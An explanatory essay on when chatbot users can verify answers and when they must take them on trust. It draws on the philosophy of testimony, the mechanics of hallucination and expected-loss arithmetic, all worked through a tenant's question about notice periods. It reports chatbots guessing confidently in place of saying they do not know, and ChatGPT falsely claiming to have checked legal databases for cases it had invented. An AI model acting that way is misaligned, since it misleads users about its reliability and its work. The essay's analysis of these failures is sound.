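# When users can check AI answers, and when they have to take them on trust

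## What it means to check an answer or take it on trust

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary written language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Many people now use them where they would once have used a search engine. A search engine leaves the user to find the information in the result pages, whereas a chatbot puts together an answer from web sources and the user may never see the pages, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes. The user can then try to find out whether the answer is right, or simply act on it.

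Suppose a tenant wants to leave her flat and asks a chatbot how much notice she must give her landlord. The reply is one month. If that is right, she can send her letter today and stop paying rent in a month, but if the correct period is two months, she will owe another month's rent on a flat she has already left.

Checking, or verification, means doing something beyond reading the answer that could show it to be wrong. The tenant checks if she looks for the notice clause in her lease or rings a housing advice line. Rereading the reply does not count. Deference means believing or acting on an answer because of who or what gave it, without checking it. She defers if she posts the letter because the chatbot has always seemed right before. Her stakes are what she loses if she acts on a wrong answer, in this case a month's rent. The burden of checking is the time, money, skill and attention it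 takes. She may need only a few minutes if the lease is in a drawer, but much more if she has to get a copy from the letting agent and then make sense of it.

Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer, underreliance means rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. These terms describe outcomes, while checking and deference describe what the user does, so a user can check an answer and still overrely on it. For example, an AI might tell a tenant that she must give one month's notice. If that is right and she accepts it without checking, she has not overrelied. If it is wrong, but she asks a friend who makes the same mistake and she then sends her notice, she has checked the answer and still overrelied. If it is right but she doesn't believe it and gives two months' notice, she has underrelied and pays for a month she did not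 need.

Here, taking an answer on trust means only deferring to it. Most philosophers think that trust in the full sense is reliance plus some extra factor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*.

### Believing what one is told

Philosophers study deference mostly under the heading of testimony, which means one person's telling another that something is so, as a source of belief or knowledge. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, the word covers any occasion on which one person tells another something, not just statements in court. Robin K. Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, gives an example in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. People say that they know their own birthday, and they know it because their parents told them. Most of what anyone knows about history, science or politics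 came the same way. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful". Gelfert adds that most philosophers accept testimony as an important source of knowledge, though they disagree about how and when a hearer can learn from it.

Reductionists, who trace their view to Hume, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker only if she has positive reasons to think the report reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. She must also have no unanswered reason for doubt, which philosophers call a defeater. On this view, testimony reduces to other sources of knowledge, because the hearer perceives that someone spoke, remembers how such reports turned out, and infers whether this one is reliable. The view is attractive because it protects against gullibility. If positive reasons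 weren't required, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a reader could justifiably believe an unknown blogger merely because she had no reason to doubt him.

Philosophers disagree about how much a listener must have confirmed for herself before she is entitled to take someone's word. Global reductionists say she needs grounds for thinking that testimony in general is reliable. Hardly anyone has the time to confirm enough history, medicine and biology to establish that, and checking one person's word by asking another only raises the same question about the second person. Local reductionists require only reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. When a friend announces a new puppy, for example, the listener can test the friend's record by going to see the dog. But a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her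 hotel seems entitled to follow the directions, though she knows almost nothing about him, and three-year-olds learn from parents whose record they have had no chance to test. Some philosophers also cite psychological evidence that people are bad at spotting false reports, though others dispute that evidence.

Anti-reductionists, following the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer has a right to believe what she is told unless she has a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt it. They treat testimony as a basic source of justification, much like eyesight. Some add that she must stay alert for defeaters. Critics reply with cases such as one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Jennifer Lackey. Someone finds a notebook dropped by aliens, written in what looks like English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no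 particular reason to doubt the report and none to accept it, and accepting it looks foolish. Hybrid views combine parts of both positions. One requires only fairly weak reasons from the hearer, provided that the speaker is in fact reliable.

Suppose the tenant had asked a neighbour. A local reductionist would ask what evidence she has that he is reliable about leases. An anti-reductionist would let her believe him unless something counted against him, such as his never having rented a home. The two will often reach the same verdict, because most adults have some sense of who is likely to know what. They differ over speakers about whom the hearer knows nothing. For a new user, a chatbot is close to such a speaker, if its answers count as testimony at all, which philosophers dispute.

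### When a layperson cannot check

The two camps disagree about what a hearer needs before she believes. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asks what she should do when she could not check what she is told even if she tried. He begins with beliefs he holds without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

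Hardwig considers a layperson, B, and an expert, A, who has evidence for some proposition p. B has not carried out the inquiry behind p, lacks the competence to do so, and might never acquire it. He cannot judge whether A's evidence is any good and may not even understand it. But he can have good reason to think that A has done the necessary inquiry, and Hardwig holds that this makes B's belief in p rational. Otherwise, he argues, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the society learned more.

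Hardwig goes further and argues that B would usually be irrational to refuse to defer, because a person who insisted on thinking everything through for himself would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than one who deferred. Asking around doesn't restore B's independence either, since a patient who asks several physicians which cardiologist is best is relying on those physicians. Hardwig even says that a patient faced with conflicting medical opinions should not read up a little and then make his own diagnosis.

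The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hardwig among the anti-reductionists. Although he requires B to have good reasons, he allows them to come from what other people say about A. A reductionist would require further support for that testimony.

Experts also have to take answers on trust outside their own specialty. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) finds a tension between valuing intellectual independence and valuing the truth, since the best way to reach an answer is typically to rely on someone else's thinking.

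Hardwig grants that deference to experts has limits. A layperson may refuse to defer if he has grounds to think that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. If the best experts disagree, he should suspend belief where he can. If he cannot find out who the experts are, he cannot rationally defer to them. Hardwig also grants that even a careful layperson will sometimes believe an impostor.

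Hardwig's argument applies less to the tenant than to particle physicists, because her question is much easier. She can probably find and read the clause on notice in her lease. She may be unable to tell whether housing law overrides the clause, and there his argument has more force. But on his account, deference is justified by good reason to believe that someone has done the inquiry, so it matters whether any inquiry supports the chatbot's answer of "one month".

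### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is built around a large language model (LLM), a mathematical system that assigns probabilities to the words that might come next in a text. In pretraining, its developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. In post-training, they adjust it further, partly using people's ratings of its replies. When the tenant sends her question, the software places it after standing instructions that she does not see, and the model generates a reply piece by piece, each piece depending on the text so far.

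Many current models generate working text before they reply. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes how the model uses this text to restate the question, try approaches and abandon those that fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a scale from "Instant" to "Pro" that lets paying users choose how much of this work the model does. The upper levels are available only on more expensive plans.

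Without web search, the model answers from patterns it learned in training and anything the user has typed or uploaded. Training data stop at a certain date, so they would not include a later change in the law on notice. With web search, the program fetches documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its reply from them. ChatGPT may start a search by itself when a question seems to need current information. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, it typically rewrites the question as one or more search queries, sends them to a search provider, and may send narrower ones after the first results come back. It can also use the user's approximate location, estimated from her internet connection. Location matters to a tenant because the rules on notice differ from place to place, but a VPN (a service that routes her connection through another location) can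 make the estimate wrong.

Neither method puts her lease in front of the model. She would have to upload it or paste in the clause.

A wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. Developers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that pretraining text carries no labels marking statements as true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and learns to produce more of it. A large model rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows regular patterns, but it can write a well-formed sentence that gives the wrong date for a pet's birthday, because those dates follow no pattern.

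Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's account, turn this into a mathematical result. They use a model's own probabilities to sort statements into valid ones and errors, and test the sorting on an even mix of both. They then prove that, when plausible errors far outnumber valid statements and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, roughly

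error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting.

Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, a model sorts them badly, and the text it generates must contain errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model is more likely to make this kind of error about the notice period in one tenant's lease than about the usual legal notice period, which probably appears on thousands of web pages.

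Post-training could in principle teach a model to reply that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests push the other way, because most of them give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. Under that rule a guess can only help. OpenAI compares two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
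|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Guesses of this kind also tend to be specific, which makes them look like knowledge. For example, a model may give a particular date when "sometime in autumn" would have been the honest answer.

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose judgments steer post-training often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, so this training adds to the effect by rewarding replies that sound sure. The models do have some information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that the confidence they assign roughly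 matches how often they are right. But the wording of a reply may not reflect this information.

### What appears on the screen

Along with the answer, the tenant may see several things that help in deciding whether to believe it, including links. ChatGPT places citations in replies that use web search and can list them in a "Sources" panel. Gemini also has a "Sources" button, though some responses come without one, according to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*.

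She may also be able to open an account of the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Using extended thinking*, Claude's chat window shows this in an expandable section above the reply, with a timer. The text is a summary written by a different model, and Anthropic does not release the original reasoning text to users or developers.

The reply may express more or less confidence, from "you must give one month" to "this is usually one month, but it depends on your lease". The companies also publish disclaimers. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong and asks users to verify important information. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells users not to rely on Gemini's responses as legal advice, which would cover a question about how much notice to give on a flat.

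## Whether a chatbot's answer can be taken on trust like a person's word

When a neighbour tells the tenant that she must give one month's notice, she assumes that he knows the rule and is saying what he thinks. People make these assumptions so often that they hardly notice them, as when a student mentions coming from Vermont, an example Magnus (2025) gives in *On trusting chatbots*. He argues that neither assumption holds for a chatbot. On most accounts, knowledge requires belief, and a speaker is sincere only if she says what she believes. A chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense, so it can neither know the notice period nor be sincere about it.

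Magnus leaves open what belief is, but he thinks anyone who credits chatbots with knowledge and sincerity has to show that these resemble human knowledge and sincerity. His main question doesn't depend on this, because people also rely on sources that clearly have no beliefs. If a shop's website lists a product as out of stock, Magnus believes it and acts on it, though he would not be shocked to find it wrong. He asks whether a chatbot's answer deserves even that much trust when the reader has no other confirmation.

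### Five ways of judging a source

One of five strategies Magnus describes for judging claims found online is to consider the authority of the source. The tenant might believe a government housing page because of who publishes it. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot have this kind of authority, because it has a model of how people write about the world but no separate model of the world itself. Its output is therefore bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech without concern for whether it is true. Magnus gives the example of two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not access.

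Some evidence suggests that language models can represent more than text. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on records of the board game Othello and found that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text also includes debates about the game's history and analysis of Shakespeare's play, any of which may affect the move it recommends. That is a reason to prefer a specialised program for Othello, but it doesn't show that a chatbot has no model of the board. The lawyers' case is also out of date, because chatbots with web search can now fetch documents. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes research agents that compare findings across several sources and change course when they conflict. A reply based on a government page has some of that page's authority if it reports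 the page correctly.

People also judge what someone knows by how they write. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, since people usually learn the language of a subject while learning the subject. A model that imitates existing text can learn the language without learning the subject. If the chatbot tells the tenant about "fixed terms" and "break clauses", this shows only that such words are common in writing about leases.

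Another strategy is to ask whether the claim is plausible. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a philosophical thesis named in only a handful of papers. ChatGPT replied that it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can reject that without knowing any philosophy, because two of the three names don't match. But Magnus thinks that plausibility can only count against a chatbot's answer. The tenant would reject an answer of ten years, but one month and two months both sound right. A plausible statement from a person is often enough, because people usually signal when they are guessing. A chatbot's hedges and confident phrases, he argues, have no connection with the claims they accompany. This is too strong, since larger models do carry some information about their own uncertainty.

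She might instead test the chatbot on something she already knows. Magnus calls this calibration, though the word means something different when applied to a language model's probabilities. If she knows the rules on deposits and a human adviser gets them right, that is some evidence that he is also right about notice periods, because it would be a coincidence if his knowledge ended exactly where hers did. Magnus sees little reason to expect the same of a chatbot, and he found that the test itself can cause errors. When he asked ChatGPT in 2023 about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis with no lead-up, it replied that it had no information. When he first asked about a related and much-discussed argument, it could explain that argument quite well, but the several paragraphs it then produced about the thesis were often terrible.

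Finally, a reader can consult several sources and believe only what more than one of them supports. Magnus thinks asking the same chatbot again, or a different one, adds little. He also asks why the tenant should consult the chatbot at all if she is going to read a government page anyway. The chatbot may help her find or understand the page. But consulting several sources is a way of checking, so it gives her no grounds for deferring to the chatbot.

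Magnus leaves open whether some people can trust a chatbot, since there may be other strategies and people can combine these. He concludes that people should not trust one without a reason they can explain clearly. Many users probably ask for less. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) suggests that a user who gets an answer without citations will likely accept it unless she knows of a reason not to, which is roughly what anti-reductionists allow with human speakers.

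### Reliable but not safe

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, grants that a chatbot's answers are very likely to be right, but argues that we still should not trust them. He first distinguishes trust in people from trust in objects. Both involve reliance, but trusting a person takes more. A client might rely on a slapdash tax adviser because the adviser's boss audits his work, and still not trust him. We feel betrayed when a person we trusted lets us down, but only disappointed when a car won't start.

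Pritchard then proposes that we can trust a person as an informant only if she believes what she tells us. He borrows an example from Jennifer Lackey of a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but he thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out that she believed none of it. He argues that a chatbot cannot meet this condition because it imitates human reasoning without understanding the language it produces, which makes it more like an instrument such as a thermometer than a person who lies.

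*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) gives this premise some support. It reports that a model's position can shift when a challenger, instead of disputing the facts, tells it to choose between trusting the challenger and trusting the anonymous texts it was trained on. But people also give way under social pressure, and we don't usually conclude that they had no beliefs.

Even if the tenant cannot trust the chatbot as a person, she might trust it as an object. Pritchard argues that this requires safety, meaning that the outcome could not easily have failed to occur. A parachute that opens 99 times out of 100 is still unsafe if a design flaw means that it comes close to failing every time. He thinks that nobody should trust such a parachute, and that skydivers carry a second one so that they could not easily be left without one that works.

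He holds that knowledge, like trust, requires a safe basis. Someone who concludes that her lottery ticket has lost only because the odds were so long is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know, because the newspaper takes care to print the right numbers and could not easily have misled her.

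The remaining step is to show that a chatbot's answers are unsafe. Pritchard points to hallucinations, including invented sources, and to systems that describe one image correctly but fail on another that looks identical to a person. A human expert who makes a mistake was trying to be accurate. A chatbot usually withdraws a false statement as soon as the user challenges it, which suggests to him that it was indifferent to the truth rather than confused or lying. It mostly gives true answers because it imitates people who give them, but it could easily give a false one. So a tenant who believes the answer "one month" only because the chatbot gave it does not know that it is correct, even if it is. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) makes the related argument that when models act correctly but wrongly explain what they did, their success looks like luck rather than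 competence.

Pritchard's argument is weakest where it moves from chatbots in general to a particular answer. Hallucinations show that some answers could easily have been false, but not that all could, since models make fewer mistakes about widely repeated rules than about rare facts. If the tenant believes the answer just because a chatbot produced it, her basis covers both kinds of question and is unsafe. If she believes it because a chatbot produced it in response to a question about a common legal rule, her basis may be safe. Pritchard could reply that the errors come in surprising places, so the tenant cannot tell beforehand which questions are safe. That is a good reason for caution, but safety depends on how easily the answer could have been wrong, not on whether she can tell.

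He accepts that chatbots can still help people gain knowledge. If the tenant is alert to hallucinations and checks the answer, her belief no longer rests on the chatbot alone, and she can come to know how much notice she must give.

### Nobody behind the answer

Other writers object that a chatbot's answer has no speaker. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 forum essay by a writer who posts as TsviBT, starts from the fact that most of what people tell each other is hard to verify. Listeners can live with this because a person who asserts something takes on obligations. She stakes some of her reputation, so others can track how often she is right and about what. She answers follow-up questions and names her sources, which lets listeners notice when two witnesses are both repeating a third. She also keeps thinking about the matter and may correct herself. According to the essay, text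 from a language model comes with none of this. TsviBT argues that readers are owed an assertion that someone takes responsibility for, so nobody should publish such text as though a person had written it.

The tenant would be wronged in this way if her letting agent pasted a chatbot's reply into an email and signed it. She would think she had the word of someone who deals with leases every day, when he might hardly have read the reply. If she asks the chatbot herself, she isn't misled about who wrote the answer, but no one takes responsibility for it.

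Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they treat assertion as an action and argue that only a moral agent can be held to account for an action. If machines cannot be responsible for their actions, they cannot be accountable for the quality of their claims. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker (2023), in *Real and Fake Testimony*, calls the output of chatbots and voice assistants fake testimony.

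A chatbot's training text contains much real testimony. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that this testimony supports an answer only if people's corrections of false claims survive the selection of the text and the training. It also predicts that a model will preserve the general patterns of what people wrote better than it preserves who wrote it, where it came from or what counted against it. For example, a model might retain that tenants usually give one month's notice but lose the fact that the writers were describing another country.

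A missing speaker matters less when readers can check a claim themselves. A commenter on the forum essay compares two hypothetical posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim in mathematics, and anyone can easily verify it. The other collects Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If a language model turns out to have written both, the number is still just as valuable, but the veterans' accounts are worthless. The answer to the tenant's question is more like the number, because she can compare it with her lease whether or not anyone vouches for it.

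Other commenters object that language models do investigate, and one points to a model that wrote code and corrected itself while working on a task. TsviBT replies that "investigation" in the essay refers to the kind that produces new concepts. But finding out a notice period doesn't require a new concept, so this reply gives the tenant little reason to reject the answer.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, accepts that chatbots lack what theories of testimony usually require. They have no intentions, nobody can assess them as responsible agents, and they cannot betray anyone's trust. But people do form beliefs from what chatbots tell them, and he proposes the term "AI-testimony" for cases that meet three conditions:

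- The output states a proposition, or the user can infer one from it.
- An AI generated the content and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved.
- The user experiences the output much as she would experience testimony from a person.

A recorded station announcement fails the test because no AI generated the words. A text message that a phone reads aloud also fails, because the sender wrote it. The tenant's answer passes easily. Freiman assigns responsibility for its truth to the people and institutions behind the system, much as trusting a bridge means trusting the people who built and maintain it. He leaves open how to divide the responsibility among them. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell examine whether the law could place this duty on the companies that provide the models.

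In a philosophy thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) objects that defining AI-testimony doesn't tell anyone when to rely on it. Bell also thinks the definition may exclude too much. Suppose a student generates several essays with different models and submits one. Her professor may recognise it as a machine's work and still learn something about Soviet media from it, but it might not qualify as AI-testimony because a human chose it. Freiman could answer that his concept identifies something for others to study. Bell grants this but points out that the study still has to be done. Freiman's full definition of gaining knowledge through AI-testimony has a further problem. It adds to the three conditions only that the proposition is true, so, read literally, it would let a tenant know her notice period from a lucky guess.

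Bell instead proposes treating the chatbot as if it were a human testifier, and judging it as we would a person wherever the resemblance holds. A chatbot can have a track record just as a person can, but it has nothing equivalent to sincerity. The comparison fails if a known difference between chatbots and people undermines the reason a way of judging works for people. Magnus's points about style and calibration describe such differences, so fluency or a few correct answers should count for less with a chatbot than with a neighbour.

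### Relying on a chatbot as an instrument

People rely on a thermometer because thermometers of that kind have proved accurate, and they do not expect it to have beliefs or answer for its readings. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, draws a connection between chatbots and scientific instruments. On this account, a chatbot's outputs literally have no meaning, and users engage in a kind of make-believe when they read them as statements, but they can still gain knowledge of the world by doing so. The thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models* concludes that a language model can sometimes count as a credible expert, but not as a credible testifier of the standard kind.

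The instrument view is based on reliabilism, the principle that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Marchal and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind note that, on this view, an AI system does not need to understand the truth as long as its answers reliably match it. The tenant could then defer to the chatbot if she had good evidence that it is usually right about questions like hers.

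That evidence is hard to get. Magnus argues that a single accuracy figure for chatbots would make no sense. The tenant would need results for the chatbot and version she is using, because a good record for ChatGPT is no evidence about Gemini, and companies change their models even between major updates. If a chatbot stops giving a well-known wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or the company may have corrected only that answer. She would also need to know whether the testers had web search on and whether they phrased their questions as a tenant would, since small changes in wording can change the reply. Most importantly, she would need to know what the questions were about.

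Suppose a chatbot gets 95 out of 100 test questions about housing right. Eighty of the questions concern general rules, and it gets all of those right. The other 20 depend on the terms of a particular lease, and it gets 15 of those right. Its error rate is 5% overall, but 25% on questions that depend on a lease, like the tenant's.

A thermometer works the same way across its range, so testing it at a few temperatures tells us how accurate it is at the temperatures in between. Chatbot questions have no such scale, and two questions about notice may look alike to a tenant even though one is answered on thousands of pages and the other depends on a recent local rule.

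Marchal and colleagues find that most current tests of factual accuracy use narrow questions drawn from fixed collections of text. They consider these tests inadequate for systems that search for live information. They call for agreed standards of competence in each field, with experts supervising the tests, before companies deploy such systems widely. They also call for tests of whether a system stays accurate as the facts change.

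The tenant could try to build up her own record of the chatbot's answers, but she would have to find out whether each one was right, and most people give notice on a flat only every few years. An instrument's record consists of checks that somebody has already made, so if nobody has checked answers to questions like hers, the instrument view gives her no grounds for deferring to the chatbot.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

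So far the tenant has had no opinion of her own. Suppose now that she half-remembers a notice period of two months, but the chatbot's answer is one month. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers what people should do in such cases if the AI is an epistemic authority, meaning roughly that it really is much better placed than the user to get the answer right.

Under what Lange calls AI Preemptionism, the AI's answer replaces the user's own reasons. The main argument for this view is that a user does best by adopting the answers of a source that is right more often than she is, and that giving weight to her own opinion risks making her less accurate. On this view, the tenant should set her memory aside and believe that the period is one month. Lange prefers the total evidence view, in which the AI's answer is a weighty reason that the user adds to her own.

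Some invented figures show how the two differ. Suppose that the chatbot is right 90% of the time about questions like this and the tenant's memory is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated, and that one month and two months are the only possibilities and equally likely at the start. If the chatbot's answer replaces her memory, she should be 90% confident in one month. If she adds the two together, the odds in favour of one month are

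(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 6 to 1,

or about 86%. She still sides with the chatbot. If her memory had agreed with it, the odds would have been 13.5 to 1, or about 93%.

She will be right equally often either way, because a memory this weak never outweighs the chatbot. But her memory can help her decide when to check, since the chance of an error is about 14% when it disagrees with the chatbot and 7% when it agrees. If her memory were right 95% of the time, a disagreement would make the odds about two to one against the chatbot, and she should believe that the period is two months.

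Lange's first objection to replacing one's own reasons is that an authority may not have considered everything the user knows. Users may assume that a successful AI system has already taken their reasons into account. If the tenant remembers two months from reading her lease, which she has not uploaded, she has evidence that the chatbot lacks. She has much less reason to doubt the chatbot if she heard it from a friend in another city. A defender of replacement could reasonably answer that the chatbot is no authority on a lease it has not been given, but the tenant would then have to work out where its authority ends before she could apply the rule.

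Lange also worries that AI systems show fewer signs of failure than human experts, such as hesitation or self-doubt, so users who depend on them may not notice when something has gone wrong. A user who discards her own reasons and accepts an answer given without any may be left with no reasons at all. If the tenant dismisses her memory of the lease, she loses the one thing that might have prompted her to reread it.

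Lange's own rule is to defer to an AI authority by default, and to withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice this comes close to replacement with exceptions, because the user defers when none of the four applies. It is also demanding, because she has to know where the system has proved reliable. Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities. The closest are narrow systems, such as medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical tests and let doctors question odd results. Under Lange's rule, the tenant should not defer, because she has no evidence that her chatbot has proved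 reliable about leases like hers. If her memory comes from the lease, she also has a reason that the chatbot did not consider.

### What each view implies about checking

The differences between these views are clearest when we compare the tenant's ordinary chatbot with an imagined one that has a copy of her lease and a well-documented record on local housing law.

| View | Ordinary chatbot | Well-tested chatbot with her lease |
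|---|---|---|
| Magnus | Check, unless she can explain clearly why she should believe the answer | The test results might give her that explanation |
| Pritchard | Check, because trust alone cannot give her knowledge | Check, unless it could not easily have been wrong |
| *LLM-generated text is not testimony* | Read the lease herself or ask a person who will stand behind the answer | The same, since a good record does not supply a speaker |
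| Freiman | The concept of AI-testimony does not settle it | The same, though she can ask which institution is responsible |
| Instrument view | Check, because she has no relevant record | Defer |
| Replacing her reasons | Check, because nothing shows that it is an authority on her lease | Defer, even though she remembers two months |
| Adding to her reasons | Check, especially because her memory disagrees | Usually defer, since it has now seen the lease she remembers |

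Most of the views lead to the same advice about the ordinary chatbot, though for different reasons, but they lead to different advice about the well-tested one. If that chatbot were wrong once in a hundred times, then under the instrument view the tenant could post her letter. Pritchard would first ask whether the other 99 answers had each come close to being wrong, as the faulty parachute came close to failing.

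## Weighing the effort of a check against what is at stake

Whether the tenant should check depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, how much harm a wrong answer would do, how long the check takes and how likely it is to find the error. If a chatbot is wrong once in a hundred times, most people would trust it on the running time of a film, but few would trust it on the dose of a dangerous medicine.

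### When a check pays

Six quantities go into the decision:

- p, the chance that the answer is wrong
- d, the chance that the check catches the error if there is one
- L, the loss from acting on a wrong answer
- c, the cost of checking
- f, the chance that the check leads the user to reject a right answer
- R, the loss from rejecting a right answer

If the user acts without checking, she loses L with probability p, so her expected loss (the average over many such decisions) is p × L. If she checks, she pays c whatever happens. When the answer is wrong, she misses the error with probability 1 − d and still loses L. When the answer is right, she rejects it with probability f and loses R. Her expected loss is then

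c + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × R.

Checking pays when this is smaller than p × L, which simplifies to

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R.

The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average. The right side is the effort the check takes, plus the harm it does when it leads the user to reject a right answer. The derivation assumes that a user who catches an error can then find the right answer with no further effort.

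Some users already reason roughly this way. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, was more likely to verify an answer if an error would have a large impact, if the answer seemed illogical, or if the participant knew too little to judge it. The impact of an error is L, and the other two conditions relate to p. The participant did not mention how long the check would take.

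### Three invented cases

In these cases the user's time is worth $24 an hour, and f is zero.

The tenant's rent is $1,500 a month, and a wrong answer from the chatbot would cost her one month's rent. Suppose the answer has an 8% chance of being wrong, and reading the lease would catch 95% of errors. Reading it would then prevent an average loss of 0.08 × 0.95 × $1,500 = $114. It would take ten minutes of her time, worth $4, so she should read it.

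That evening she asks the chatbot how long a film lasts. A wrong answer could cost her $2 in extra parking, so with the same p and d, a check prevents an average loss of $0.15. Looking up the running time takes two minutes and costs $0.80, so she should take the chatbot's word for it.

The third user is a lawyer whose chatbot has drafted a memo citing 30 court decisions. Each citation has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.98^30, or about 55%, which leaves a 45% chance of at least one error. Checking each citation takes six minutes, so checking them all takes three hours, or $72 of her time. If she catches 95% of errors, the chance that a wrong citation survives falls to about 3%. If a wrong citation would cost her $3,000, checking reduces her expected loss by about $1,275. Checking would still be worthwhile if her time were worth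 ten times as much.

She also has to compare those three hours with the drafting time the chatbot saved. She is still two hours ahead if writing the memo herself would have taken five hours, but she has lost an hour if it would have taken two.

Setting f to zero makes checks look better than they are. The tenant might misread her lease, reject the correct answer of one month's notice and give two months' instead, which would also cost her a month's rent. If she had a 2% chance of doing this when the answer was right, the right side of the rule would rise from $4 to about $32, and the check would still be worthwhile. At 8% it would rise to just over $114, and she would be slightly better off not checking. In *Checking Again*, the philosopher Jane Friedman mentions Lara Buchak's related point that further tests or checks carry risks of their own.

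The tenant can also use the rule to decide when to stop checking. If her lease agrees with the chatbot, the chance that the answer is wrong falls from 8% to about 0.4%. A second, equally good check would prevent an average loss of about $6, so it would barely be worth another $4. A third would prevent an average loss of about 30 cents. These figures assume that the checks would not fail for the same reason, but if she misunderstood the clause the first time, she will probably misunderstand it again.

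### When errors are rare

If f is zero, a check is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than c ÷ (p × d), where c is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the answer is wrong, and d is the share of errors the check catches. Suppose a check costs $4 and catches 90% of errors. If one answer in ten is wrong, the check is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $44. If one in a hundred is wrong, the threshold rises to about $444, because the user makes a hundred checks, rather than ten, for each wrong answer.

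So as chatbots improve, it makes sense to check fewer of their answers. But people get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. Psychologists who study visual search call this the prevalence effect. For example, people who look for weapons in luggage scans miss a larger share of them when few bags contain one. If a user catches 90% of errors when one answer in ten is wrong, but only 60% when one in a hundred is, the break-even loss at the lower error rate is about $667, instead of the $444 it would be if the user still caught 90%.

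The effect probably matters more to the lawyer than to the tenant. By the twenty-fifth citation, the lawyer has seen a long run of correct ones and may only glance at the rest. The tenant is looking for only one clause, so they haven't had time to get bored.

### Checking a sample

Someone with many similar answers can check some of them to estimate how often the rest are wrong. Suppose a letting agency has used a chatbot to answer 1,000 tenants' questions. It picks 30 answers at random, checks them carefully and finds no errors. This is less reassuring than it sounds:

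| True error rate | Chance that 30 random answers are all right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

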